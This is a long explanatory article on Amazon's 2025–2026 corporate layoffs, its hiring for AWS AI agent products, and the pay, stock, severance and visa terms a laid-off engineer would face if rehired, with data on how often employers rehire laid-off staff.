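Galetti promised in both memos that hiring would continue, but she did not name the "strategic areas" or the functions "critical to our future". Recruitment for AI agents in August 2026 is therefore consistent with what Amazon had said and does not by itself mark a change of course. Galetti told departing employees they could look for another role before they left, but she did not say whether Amazon would otherwise draw on them for the new hiring.

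### Senator Gallego's questions

On December 1, 2025, between the two large rounds, US Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Jassy and asked for much of the information that the notices lack. Gallego (2025) asked five groups of questions and requested written answers by December 15.

He asked what had driven the cuts and requested a breakdown by business unit, job category and state. He asked how far automation, AI and offshoring had influenced them, and which functions Amazon had replaced or consolidated. He also asked how many of the affected people had moved into comparable jobs at Amazon, and whether they had received preference when they applied. His remaining questions were about retraining and what Amazon would do to prevent further job losses as it used more AI.

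In the letter, Gallego quoted Jassy's June message and objected that Jassy had urged workers to educate themselves without firmly committing the company to retraining them. Gallego did not claim to know that AI had caused the layoffs. He also asked about offshoring, a useful question because Amazon could move a Seattle job elsewhere instead of eliminating it, and the company had said little publicly about where the remaining work would be done.

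It is unclear whether Amazon replied. A company does not have to answer a letter from one senator, and a private reply might never become public. The January memo and later press statements include none of the figures Gallego requested. To answer fully, Amazon would have had to disclose how many AWS employees were in the first round and how many of the people affected had found other jobs at the company. It would also have had to address AI in more detail than it did in a remark on a call with investors.

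### The reasons given in late 2026

Amazon used a standard sentence to explain its smaller rounds of cuts. In October 2026, a spokesperson said the company had adjusted parts of the Stores business because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". In December, Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser used the same words about "parts of our teams in particular businesses" and added that the company wanted to "move fast as we innovate for customers".

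The sentence explains very little. It tells employees that Amazon prefers the new structure, which they could have inferred from Amazon adopting it. It doesn't mention layers or culture, or identify the priorities. The October 2025 memo at least made an argument that someone could check by counting levels of management before and after.

Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert, writes that Amazon insisted AI was not behind the December cuts. This would match what Jassy had been saying since October 2025. But the company statements that KIRO 7 and Human Resources Director quoted do not mention AI, so the denial is less well supported than the cuts themselves.

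## Why is Amazon hiring for AI and cloud work while it cuts other jobs?

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is growing several times as fast as its shopping business. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS sales rose 39% from a year earlier, while Amazon reported growth of 6% in its North American shopping business and 5% in its international one. Most of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, fell in an earlier quarter this year, which lowered the shopping figures slightly but explains only a small part of the gap.

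Growth in AI and cloud work gives Amazon a reason to hire there while it cuts jobs elsewhere. Its December 2026 job cuts came on the same day that AWS chief executive Matt Garman announced new chips and services for AI agents at the re:Invent conference. But growth explains only part of the pattern, because Amazon has also cut AWS and AI staff.

### Sales, orders and capital spending

At its third-quarter pace, AWS would take in $184 billion in a year. Amazon expects AWS sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double the business in two years.

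Some of that growth is already under contract. AWS's order backlog, the services customers have agreed to buy but AWS has not yet delivered, was $578 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The backlog had at least doubled in a year and equals about three years of sales at the current rate. AWS's main difficulty is therefore building capacity fast enough. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,000 a day, and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026).

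Amazon's capital spending, which covers things that last for years, such as buildings and computers, was $128 billion in 2025. In February 2026 Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $220 billion. Most of the money is for AWS, though the total also includes robots and satellites. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, $42.4 billion less than the company spent on property and equipment. A year earlier, it had $14.8 billion left over after this spending.

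The layoffs could help Amazon pay for data centres, but the savings would cover only a small part of that shortfall. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, which is a guess, cutting them all with no new hiring would save $7.5 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of the shortfall and about 3% of planned capital spending for 2026.

### Which jobs does the spending create?

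Most of the money spent on building data centres goes to chip makers, contractors, equipment suppliers and other companies whose workers are not on Amazon's payroll. A finished data centre needs technicians and electricians, but few relative to its construction cost.

The spending creates work for Amazon's own engineers mainly because small improvements are worth so much at this scale. Amazon's capital spending was $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone. Getting 1% more work out of everything that money bought would be worth roughly $760 million of new equipment, enough to pay 1,000 engineers $760,000 each for a year.

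Amazon also designs some of its own chips, such as Trainium for AI and Graviton for general computing. This takes hardware designers and people who write compilers, the programs that translate a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, so it will probably need engineers to support the chips in data centres it doesn't run.

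Much other software work grows more slowly than the number of machines. A program that assigns customers' jobs to 100,000 servers may need some rewriting to handle 200,000, but it doesn't need twice as many programmers. The same is true of sales work when a few customers place enormous orders. *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (Knight, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is spending more than $110 billion on AWS. Anthropic has its own expert engineers, so it probably needs far less help from AWS's solutions architects than thousands of hospitals and retailers would if they spent the same total.

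AWS's operating income rose 56% in a year while its sales rose 39%, so its costs grew more slowly than its sales. The rise in sales therefore doesn't imply a similar rise in jobs. AWS could even employ fewer people overall while competing hard for a few kinds of specialist.

### What does the AI agent organisation build?

The organisation whose recruiters wrote to former employees in August 2026 was formed the year before. Garman announced it in an internal email in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS forms new group focused on agentic AI* (2025). He wrote that AI agents could become "the next multi-billion business for AWS", and chose Sivasubramanian to lead the group and report directly to him. Sivasubramanian had been at Amazon for about two decades and had most recently run AWS's database, analytics and AI services, NBC Washington reported.

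In an agent, a language model reads the task and chooses a tool, such as a database search. Ordinary software runs the tool and gives the result to the model, which chooses the next step, and so on until the task is finished. Engineers call the software around the model a harness. To use an agent for real work, a company also needs somewhere to run it, a way to store what it has found so far, limits on what it can access and a log of what it did.

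AWS sells these surrounding parts, and in July 2025 it launched a set of agent services at an event in New York. In *Amazon's AWS has joined the AI agent craze*, Del Rey (2025) thought the harder job would be showing large companies how to use them, and described Sivasubramanian's task as convincing the business world that agents were here to stay. AWS therefore needs people who can explain and sell agents as well as people who can build them.

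By late 2026, Amazon's range included AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, and Strands, a set of free tools for building them. Amazon says the Strands harness completes tasks for 32% less than other harnesses using the same models, with equal or better accuracy. For a customer running millions of tasks, that saving could matter more than a slightly better model.

The organisation did not exist before March 2025, so if recruiters email someone who left Amazon before then, rehiring that person would not restore a job cut in the recent layoffs. Someone laid off in October 2025 or later might have worked there.

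### What did AWS announce in December 2026?

Garman's theme at re:Invent was that agents had become AWS's new customers. He said people who can't trust an agent to behave as expected will "only use them for small tasks" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). AWS executives similarly said in interviews before the conference that companies give agents real work once they can see what the agents do and prove that they stay within limits (Faye, 2026, *AWS executives*).

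The main new product of this kind is Greenlight. CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, explains it with the example of a shop that lets an agent give refunds of up to $200. The shop writes the rule in ordinary language, and Greenlight turns it into formal logic that a computer can check. If a customer talks the agent into a refund of $201, Greenlight's check, which happens outside the model, still blocks the payment before it reaches the shop's systems.

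The table lists Greenlight and four other launches. AWS has not said who built them, so the last column is an inference from what each product does.

| Launch | What it does | Specialists it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Greenlight | Checks an agent's actions against a company's rules | Experts in formal logic, security engineers |
| Context | Gives agents one agreed meaning for a company's business terms | Database and data engineers |
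| IAM for Agents | Gives each agent its own identity and permissions | Security and identity engineers |
| Ergo | An AI model for programming and tasks of many steps, which customers can download | Machine learning scientists and engineers |
| Trainium3SR | Produces a model's answers faster | Chip designers, compiler engineers |

Albertson credits the launches to AWS as a whole, so it is unclear which of them came from Sivasubramanian's organisation. At least some work on agents happens elsewhere, including in AWS Identity. Its director of applied science, Neha Rungta, told the conference that an agent should choose its plan "but definitely not its permissions".

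Some of the launches had little to do with engineering. One of the eight most important, according to *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026), was a tool that helps AWS's partner companies plan and pay for marketing campaigns. Growth at AWS creates work for marketing staff too, even though Amazon cut marketing jobs in October 2025.

### The skills Amazon wants and the jobs it cut

Job titles don't reliably distinguish the people Amazon cut from the people it wants. Software development engineers were the largest group in the Washington layoff notices, but Amazon also needs people with that title to build agents. An engineer who kept the Kindle store running can have the same title as one who writes security software for AWS. The notices also included applied scientists, a title that people like Rungta's colleagues hold.

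Amazon also changed what it expects of its programmers when it revised its role guideline for software development engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026) wrote in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, whichever tools an engineer uses. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, Bishop (2026) described the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses. He also reported that Velocity Labs, a team inside AWS, took an open-source AI model from idea to public release in less than a week. A team working at that speed has little time to teach a new colleague how Amazon releases software.

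In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, Beth Galetti (2026), the human resources chief who announced the layoffs, described writing 100,000 lines of code with AI tools. Lines of code are a bad measure of useful software, and Galetti began her career as a developer. Still, if a senior executive can produce that much alongside another job, the ability to write routine code is no longer scarce. Fewer people can tell whether an agent's permissions are safe or why a chip is sitting idle. Amazon could plausibly have too many programmers and too few of these specialists.

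Retraining might close some of the gap. Galetti wrote that Amazon was investing $2.5 billion to prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work. That averages at most $50 a person, which can pay for online lessons but not for retraining a web developer as a chip designer. Fifty million is also about 30 times Amazon's workforce, so nearly all of the people who benefit must be outside the company.

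### Cutting AI staff a month before the emails

In July 2026 Amazon confirmed that it was "eliminating some roles" in its artificial general intelligence organisation, but did not say how many. A spokesperson told CRN that building large models was still one of the most important things Amazon was working on, but that the company was "sharpening our focus" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). Within a week, news emerged that Amazon was phasing out several of its own models and reorganising its AI teams (PYMNTS, 2026, *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*). The agent organisation's recruiters were writing to former AI staff in August.

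Cutting some AI jobs while hiring for others can make sense because training a large model and building services around it are different jobs. Amazon can make money from those services using other companies' models, as it already does through Bedrock. 华尔街见闻 reported that Jassy expects there to be six to eight similarly good models within two or three years, and most companies to use several of them. If he is right, Amazon has less need for the best model of its own and more need for people who can make any model useful to a business.

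Ergo complicates this explanation. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so Amazon was still investing in large models five months after the July cuts. Amazon most likely wanted fewer model projects, with more effort on each, which would still leave some skilled people without a project.

Few of the people cut in July could have received the August emails as former employees. Amazon gave affected staff in the United States 90 days of pay and benefits, so most of them were probably still on the payroll when recruiters sent the emails. A manager who wanted any of them for the agent organisation could have arranged an internal move.

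### Competition for AI specialists

Amazon competes for AI staff with companies it also does business with. OpenAI and Meta both signed new agreements with AWS in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. An engineer who leaves AWS for Anthropic may still add to demand for AWS's data centres, but AWS has to replace that engineer.

Amazon's reputation in generative AI is a weakness in recruiting. Hof (2026) wrote in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* that the company "has been seen, sometimes correctly, as falling behind" its rivals. A researcher who can choose between employers may prefer the one with the best-known models. Hof thought the December launches were a credible attempt to catch up, but they came more than three months after the August emails, too late to help those recruiters.

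In August 2025, Business Insider reported on an internal Amazon document that listed pay, the return-to-office policy and the company's reputation for lagging in AI as obstacles to hiring AI specialists. This is better evidence than an outsider's opinion because it came from people who worked on recruitment at Amazon. But the document was a year old by the time of the outreach, and it doesn't show how many candidates turned Amazon down or why.

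Amazon has also lost senior AI leaders. Vasi Philomin, an AWS vice president who worked on generative AI, left in 2025. In December 2025 Jassy announced that Rohit Prasad, who had led the artificial general intelligence organisation, would leave too. Prasad's departure came with a reorganisation that put AI models, chips and quantum computing under one executive, so it may have had more to do with Amazon's internal plans than with competition from rivals. Neither departure is strong evidence of how easily Amazon can keep engineers at lower levels.

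Any shortage of technology workers is narrow. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in 2026 and Microsoft another 4,800, according to Ramesh, so there was no general lack of technology workers looking for jobs. Companies were competing for a much smaller group with recent experience of building AI systems, many of whom already had good jobs. Google has also rehired former staff, who made up about 20% of the software engineers it hired for AI work in 2025, according to a CNBC report cited by Ramesh. Amazon's outreach to former AI staff was therefore common practice in this market, and is weak evidence that Amazon was in more trouble than its rivals.

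The office policy may further reduce the number of candidates available to Amazon. A specialist who lives far from an Amazon office must move or look elsewhere, and higher pay may not change that. The AWS Finance recruiter evidently thought the policy was worth asking about, though Amazon denies seeking out people who left because of it.

### Why recruiters turn to former employees

Former employees already know how Amazon works. Its engineers use many tools that the company built for itself, and its managers read long memos together before discussing a decision. An outsider with excellent machine learning skills may need months to get used to these practices, while someone who spent five years at AWS mostly has to catch up on what has changed. 凤凰网 reported that ADP, a payroll company, makes the same argument for returning workers in general, saying that they become productive sooner and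 can bring skills that are hard to find. Whether returning workers do better than other new hires is a question for research.

Amazon may also still have former employees' job levels, performance reviews and reasons for leaving, whereas a stranger's application consists mainly of the applicant's own claims. A recruiter can search the records for people who worked on machine learning and write to them without waiting for them to apply. That may have mattered more after Amazon laid off recruiters in October 2025.

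Some of this knowledge goes out of date. A person who left AWS in 2022 has never worked on AgentCore or Greenlight, though they would know much of the older storage and security software beneath them. But an engineer who left for a rival or a start-up may have spent the years since building agents, and may return with experience that Amazon's own staff lack.

Amazon's old performance reviews can be especially useful for people it laid off. A restructuring removes good engineers along with the products they worked on, and an outside employer may wonder why a candidate lost the job. Amazon's recruiters can check those reviews to see whether the person's work was good.

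## How would a former employee return, and on what terms?

A good past performance review may lead an Amazon recruiter to email a laid-off engineer, but it doesn't entitle the engineer to a job. Amazon does not appear to have published a procedure for rehiring corporate staff, so the likely route has to be inferred from its layoff memos, its general hiring pages and a few individual cases.

Suppose Tom, the invented AWS engineer whose role Amazon cut in January 2026, had joined in late August 2024 on a base salary of $170,000, with $200,000 of company stock promised over four years.

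| Step | When, for Tom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid search for another role at Amazon | January 28 to April 28, 2026 | Documented for laid-off staff |
| Severance | From late April | Documented, but not the current amounts |
| Rehire eligibility | After April | Documented as possible for laid-off staff; criteria unknown |
| Recruiter's email | September | Documented for former employees; news reports say they included some laid-off people, but identify none |
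| Interviews | October | Documented for ordinary applicants; a shorter version for one former employee |
| Level, pay and new stock | October | Inferred from the terms for new hires |
| First day back | November | Office rule documented; treatment of past service unknown |

### Ninety days on the payroll

Halverson, in *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs, leaving workers feeling 'expendable'*, described an AWS security engineer whose phone prompted him at 3 a.m. to re-enter his password. The password didn't work, and he learned from his email that he had been laid off in the January round.

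Tom would then have 90 days to find another role at Amazon, as most US employees did. Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs* quotes Amazon's promise to Washington state that anyone who accepted a transfer before the separation date would stay employed. Amazon told GeekWire that the 90 days came with full pay and benefits in a smaller set of cuts in late 2025.

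In October 2025, Galetti also promised that recruiters would "prioritize internal candidates". She did not repeat this promise in Amazon's January memo, though recruiters may have kept doing it. Either way, Tom would have had a lot of competition. Some people laid off in October were still on the payroll in the spring, so two groups of laid-off staff were looking for internal openings at the same time.

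When Amazon closed its Virginia grocery stores, it promised pay up to the separation date only to people who did not resign first. If the same rule covers corporate staff and Tom gets an outside offer in March, leaving early to take it would cost him the rest of his notice pay, and probably his severance.

### Severance and its conditions

If Tom hasn't found an internal role by April 28, Amazon pays him severance, helps him look for work elsewhere, and provides health insurance benefits where applicable. It offered the same support to people who chose not to look for an internal role.

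Galetti gave no severance amounts in either memo. The best guide is the 2022 round of layoffs, when Amazon paid one week of base salary for every six months of service, up to 20 weeks, according to Fortune (2022). It also paid $297 per week of severance towards continuing health insurance. Fired's *Amazon's 2025 Layoffs*, on a website that collects severance terms, forecast the same weekly rate for 2025.

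Under the 2022 formula, Tom's 20 months of service would earn him three weeks' pay, or about $9,800. His 90 days on the payroll are worth about $42,000. Reaching the 20-week maximum would take ten years at Amazon.

The actual terms may be better than this. GeekWire reported that Amazon estimated severance costs of about $1.8 billion for the 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, an average of almost $129,000 per role. That average doesn't show what someone with Tom's short service would get, because senior and long-serving people would raise it and the estimate may include costs other than severance pay.

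American employers usually pay severance only to people who sign away their legal claims against the company, so Tom probably had to sign such an agreement. Some agreements also restrict rehiring or require people who return quickly to repay part of their severance. Neither condition appears in the memos, and a permanent bar would seem to conflict with Amazon's statement that laid-off people can be eligible for rehire. Tom would still want to read his agreement before answering a recruiter.

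### Eligibility and the recruiter's email

Neither Ian Wilson, the AWS executive who discussed rehiring in 2023, nor Amazon's spokeswoman in 2026 explained how the company decides who is eligible for rehire. Halverson noted that Amazon had not described either large round of layoffs as driven by performance. Tom's record is therefore probably clear, though a person's record could contain a problem unrelated to the layoff.

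Eligibility gives Tom no priority over anyone else. In its Virginia letter, Amazon called the separations permanent and said that neither it nor its affiliates recognise "bumping rights", which let a laid-off worker take the job of a colleague with less service. The letter concerned shop workers, but Amazon described the rule as general. Tom has to apply for an opening or hope that a recruiter writes to him, whereas a car worker with a union contract might be called back in order of seniority.

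### The interviews, and what a short version could omit

Amazon's interview guide is for applicants in general and describes no separate route for former employees. The first step after the application is a 30- to 45-minute phone call with a recruiter or hiring manager about basic qualifications and pay expectations. Candidates who pass go on to the "loop", which consists of four to six interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each, or three to six hours in total.

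The interviewers include the hiring manager, members of the team and people from other parts of the company. For technical jobs, about half the process is technical, with live coding and system design. The rest covers past behaviour, which interviewers compare with Amazon's 16 Leadership Principles. They expect each answer to describe the situation, the task, what the candidate did and the result. The interviewers then meet to discuss the candidate, who usually hears back within five business days.

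One interviewer, the Bar Raiser, usually works on another team and so doesn't need the vacancy filled. The Bar Raiser and the hiring manager drive the decision together. According to Amazon's advice page for candidates, the standard is to have better skills than 50% of would-be peers in similar roles. Bar Raisers also question the other interviewers in the debrief. Fortune (2024) reported that one Bar Raiser liked to ask what Amazon would miss out on by not hiring the candidate.

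The single round that the AWS Finance recruiter described is too short for four to six full interviews, so Amazon would have to leave something out, though it isn't known what. For Tom, it could most easily drop the behavioural questions, because it has 20 months of evidence about how he works. His old reviews are a weaker substitute for the technical interviews, because he used to work on machine learning models and would now be building AI agents.

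Dropping the Bar Raiser would be the most questionable way to shorten the hiring process, because that outsider is there to check the judgement of people like a hiring manager who remembers Tom fondly. The engineers Tom would be compared with may also have changed since 2024. Being better than half of those who remain is harder than before if the layoffs removed weaker engineers, but it may be no harder if they removed good engineers along with unwanted products.

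### Level and pay

Amazon puts its engineers on numbered levels. The entry level is for people with up to three years' experience. Its base salary was roughly $155,000 to $175,000, according to Leon Staff (2026), a staffing firm using data from the pay website Levels.fyi. Median total pay, including stock and bonus, was $190,151.

Negotiations would naturally start at Tom's old level, but no public rule entitles him to it. Amazon's *How we hire* has separate preparation material for mid-level engineers, senior engineers and managers, which suggests that the level depends mostly on the opening and the interviews. A former manager may find it harder than Tom to return at their old level, because Amazon has been removing layers of management and may have fewer such jobs.

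Someone who spent their time away at a start-up might come back at a higher level, but Tom has been out of work since April and has less to bargain with.

### What happens to the stock

A laid-off employee can lose the most money in restricted stock units, which Amazon pays out slowly at first. Ferrante's *Amazon's 5/15/40/40 Vesting*, a financial adviser's page, gives the schedule as 5% of the grant in the first year, 15% in the second and 40% in each of the next two. Avier Advisors' *Amazon RSUs* lists payments after 12 and 24 months and then every six months. Leon Staff's 2026 pay figures also use 5% for the first year, so this still appears to be the standard schedule for new hires.

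The table applies it to Tom's original $200,000 grant and to a new one of the same size, assuming equal payments in the last two years and a constant share price.

| Months after the grant | Payment | Running total | Original grant | New grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | August 2025, received | November 2027 |
| 24 | $30,000 | $40,000 | August 2026, lost | November 2028 |
| 30 | $40,000 | $80,000 | February 2027, lost | May 2029 |
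| 36 | $40,000 | $120,000 | August 2027, lost | November 2029 |
| 42 | $40,000 | $160,000 | February 2028, lost | May 2030 |
| 48 | $40,000 | $200,000 | August 2028, lost | November 2030 |

Tom leaves after 20 months with $10,000 and loses $190,000. The new grant has paid only $160,000 after three and a half years, so he must stay in the new job for the full four years to receive the sum he lost. Without the layoff, he would have had it by August 2028, 27 months earlier.

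Severance doesn't change the result. Fortune reported that stock continued to vest during the severance period in 2022, but three more weeks would bring Tom to less than 21 months, and the payment was due at 24. Even if his 20 months are counted to the day he heard the news, 90 days of notice and three weeks of severance would leave him about ten days short. His severance pay is about a twentieth of the value of the stock he lost.

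A colleague hired a few months earlier, with 22 months of service on January 28, would still be on the payroll at the two-year mark because of the notice period, and would normally receive the $30,000. The layoff date Amazon chooses can therefore affect how much an employee receives more than its severance formula does.

Returning employees presumably do not regain the unvested stock they lost when they left. Amazon's *Employment Agreement* with the executive Thomas Szkutak, an early example of its terms, made unvested stock subject to forfeiture when employment ended. No published rule provides for restoring it after rehiring, though a recruiter who badly wants someone could offer a larger new grant.

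Amazon makes up for the slow early vesting with cash sign-on bonuses. Leon Staff put these at about $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year and $15,000 to $35,000 in the second for entry-level engineers. If Tom gets the same terms as an outside hire, his bonuses would exceed the $40,000 of stock due to him in those two years, except at the low end of the range. If Amazon's share price has risen since 2024, the shares he lost are now worth more than $190,000, and a new $200,000 grant buys fewer shares than it would have then.

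### The first day back

The office rule still applies, so Tom should expect to work in the office five days a week from his first day. If he moved away from Seattle to save money after April, he would have to move back or find a team with an office near his new home. Amazon does make exceptions. Its notice of 84 job cuts in Washington in late 2025 included six remote workers, according to GeekWire.

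Tom would also return to a job description he had never worked under, since Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers in October.

It is unclear whether Amazon counts Tom's earlier 20 months toward his new service. This would make little difference to his severance. If Amazon laid him off again after another 20 months, he would get six weeks' pay if both periods counted and three if they didn't. But a returning employee with ten years of earlier service would lose the right to as much as 20 weeks' pay under the 2022 formula if their service restarted at zero.

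US law preserves a little of Tom's seniority by counting his earlier service towards the 12 months with the employer required for federal family leave. But he must also have worked 1,250 hours in the year before the leave, so he would probably have to work for several months after returning before he qualified.

### Workers on employer-sponsored visas

An engineer on an H-1B, the usual visa for foreign technology workers, has much less time than Tom. US immigration rules allow up to 60 days after the job ends, or less if the engineer's permitted stay ends sooner. Within that time, the engineer must normally leave the country, change to another immigration status or have a new employer file a petition.

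The 60 days normally start after the last day of paid employment, so the paid notice period gives workers more time, but severance pay does not. A colleague of Tom's who left on April 28 would have had until June 27. The AI agent organisation's recruiters sent their emails in August, and by then the colleague would probably have found another employer, changed status or left the country.

Amazon could still rehire a former employee who held an H-1B visa. If they have joined another company, Amazon can file its own petition so they can change jobs. If they have gone abroad, they can usually avoid the annual H-1B lottery as long as they have been through it before and have not used up the six-year limit, but the paperwork takes time and they may have to apply for a visa at a consulate. Fortune's source said Amazon gave employees no specific details about immigration support during the 2022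 layoffs.

### Is the offer worth taking?

Economists have found that layoffs reduce people's earnings for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who had left struggling firms had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that men who lost jobs in mass layoffs lost, in total over many years, 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

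These figures probably overstate what Tom should expect. The workers in both studies had been with their employers for several years, and many had skills that were of little use elsewhere. An engineer who spent 20 months on machine learning at AWS has less tenure to lose and can use most of those skills at another company.

The most relevant study for an offer from a former employer is *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020), which used records from Washington state during and after the Great Recession. It found that 70% of displaced workers moved to employers that generally paid as well as the old one or better, yet their own wages still fell substantially. More than half of the wage loss came from losing a particularly good match between worker and employer.

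Returning to Amazon might restore some of that match. This is most likely for someone like Paige Cipriani, who rejoined the same marketing team in 2023, as The Tribune reported. Tom would be joining a different team to do different work, so he could use his knowledge of Amazon's tools and customs again, but the job might not suit him unusually well. The study did not test what happened to people who went back.

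Evidence on how former Amazon employees fared in 2025 and 2026 is thin and consists mostly of regional figures and a few interviews. The unemployment rate in the Seattle area was 5.1% in January 2026, well above the national average, which OPB blamed on layoffs at technology companies. One former employee, McClain, whom Amazon had laid off in October, was still looking for work and writing a book. The Seattle Times (2026) reported in February that tech companies had laid off almost 9,800 people in Washington since January 2025. Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs accounted for nearly half of that total. Many of Tom's competitors for local jobs would therefore have worked at Amazon too.

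That doesn't show that most of them struggled. People who are still looking for work are easier for reporters to find than people who started a new job in December, and an area's unemployment rate includes shop assistants and builders as well as engineers. An AI specialist may have had several offers by the spring while a recruiter or program manager had none.

Some would want to return for reasons other than pay. Several people told Halverson they had loved working at Amazon. The AWS security engineer didn't regret his time there, although he said he had worked 80 hours a week instead of 40 in the months between the two rounds. If Tom returned to those hours on the same salary, he would earn half as much per hour as he would in a 40-hour week.

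If Tom has no other offer, he would probably do well to accept, since $170,000 a year is worth having even if he never receives most of the stock. If he does have another offer, he has to consider how long the Amazon job is likely to last. Most large technology companies pay out a quarter of a stock grant each year, according to Ferrante. If Tom lost his job again after 20 months, he would keep $50,000 of a $200,000 grant at a company with that schedule, but only $10,000 at Amazon, plus whatever sign-on bonus he had negotiated.

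## How often do employers rehire people they laid off?

About one in twenty workers laid off by large employers returns to the same company, according to the best available estimate. Some coverage of Amazon's outreach also quoted a figure of 35%, which measures something else.

### ADP's count of returning employees

In *Boomerang hiring makes a comeback* (2025), Richardson, the chief economist of the payroll company ADP, reported that returning employees made up 35% of US new hires in March 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, which was also the average since 2018. The share was 26% in March 2022, when a record number of Americans were quitting their jobs.

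ADP runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers, about one in six, at over 500,000 employers, according to Brynjolfsson in *How representative is ADP employment data?* These workers are not a random sample because they all work for ADP's customers, which lean towards manufacturing, the Northeast and larger workplaces.

ADP counts someone as a boomerang if they were active on an employer's payroll, went inactive and then returned. The person need not have been laid off or have worked elsewhere in between. Richardson mentions no minimum absence and no exclusion of seasonal staff, so a ski instructor who comes back every December seems to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also includes rehired, seasonal and short-term workers in its monthly count of hires.

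It is harder to tell whether ADP includes people who were away only briefly. Brynjolfsson distinguishes between people on a company's payroll and those it paid in a given period. A nurse's return from unpaid leave would not count as a hire if she stayed on the payroll, but it might if her hospital marked her as inactive. The 35% therefore probably includes many seasonal workers and some people returning from leave, but Richardson gives no breakdown.

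ADP also uses the term "new hire" inconsistently. Richardson's *New hires, old pay* defined new hires as people joining an employer for the first time, which would make the boomerang share zero. Three months later, Richardson's (2025) *Job growth is sluggish, but new hires are on the upswing. How?* defined them as workers added to a payroll in the last three months. The 35% figure must be based on something like the later definition.

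凤凰网 reported that returners made up nearly two-thirds of new hires in the technology sector. ADP's article calls the sector "information", which also includes publishers, film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. The median annual pay of new hires there was $34,320 in October 2025, about a fifth of an entry-level Amazon engineer's base salary, so most were not full-time software engineers. The two-thirds figure is also for a single month. The average was 45% over the preceding year and 30% since 2018, slightly below the average for all sectors.

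### Visier's count of laid-off people

*Layoff Boomerangs*, by the workforce analytics company Visier, reports that companies eventually rehired about 5.3% of the employees they laid off. The figure first appeared in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), which also reported that rehiring had recently become more common.

Visier used the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations around the world. That total includes people who kept their jobs, and Visier's article does not give the number who lost theirs. According to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, a summary of a Business Insider article, Visier used data from 2018 to 2024 and counted people who returned within 15 months, so the 5.3% would not include anyone who came back later.

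People who returned did so after just under six months on average, and most were back within ten months. High performers returned at 2.2 times the rate of other employees. If one in five of the laid-off workers was a high performer, which is a guess, about 9.4% of the high performers returned and 4.3% of the rest. Tom's chance would therefore be less than one in ten, even with an excellent record. Managers returned at a rate 68% higher than people who managed nobody, and employees with 10 to 15 years of service returned at a rate 42% higher than those with shorter or longer service.

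Visier sells workforce analytics software, and its article urges companies to analyse workforce data before cutting jobs, so it has an interest in making rehiring look common and expensive. But its 5.3% figure comes from employment records, and it is a better guide to a laid-off worker's chances of being rehired than a Robert Half survey cited by Ramesh, because that survey counts managers rather than workers. It found that three in ten hiring managers who had cut roles after adopting AI later rehired for the same or similar ones.

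### Why the two figures can't be compared

ADP's figure is a share of the people a company hires, while Visier's is a share of the people it lays off. Suppose a company lays off 30,000 people and rehires 1,590 of them, which matches Visier's rate of 5.3%. Those 1,590 people are about 32% of its new hires if it hires 5,000 people over the same period, but about 3% if it hires 50,000, even though a laid-off worker's chance of being rehired is the same in both cases.

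ADP also counts people who left by choice, and they can be numerous. IT Brew reports that returning employees made up 28% of new hires in Visier's earlier study of people who had resigned. Fortune (2022) puts the share at one-third over three years and 28% for the first few months of 2022. By either account, Visier found that people who had resigned made up about 30% of new hires, while only about 5% of laid-off people were rehired.

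Returners' share of hires can rise even when no more people are returning. Suppose a company hires 31 returners and 69 newcomers, then later hires 31 returners and only 58 newcomers. The returners' share rises from 31% to 35%. A drop in newcomers could therefore explain ADP's whole increase between March 2024 and March 2025. Richardson suggests other causes, including scarce skills and workers who regretted changing jobs, but also notes that hiring had become more cautious.

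### What economists have found about recall

*Recall and Unemployment* (Fujita and Moscarini, 2017) is the main study of how many unemployed Americans go back to their last employer. It used 1990 to 2013 data from a Census Bureau survey that follows the same people for several years, and found that over 40% of workers who left a job and became unemployed returned to the same employer.

Many of these people had expected to return. Workers on temporary layoff have a return date or expect to be recalled within six months, and about 86% of those who found work again were back with their old employer. About 20% of workers who lost their jobs with no sign that they would be needed again also returned.

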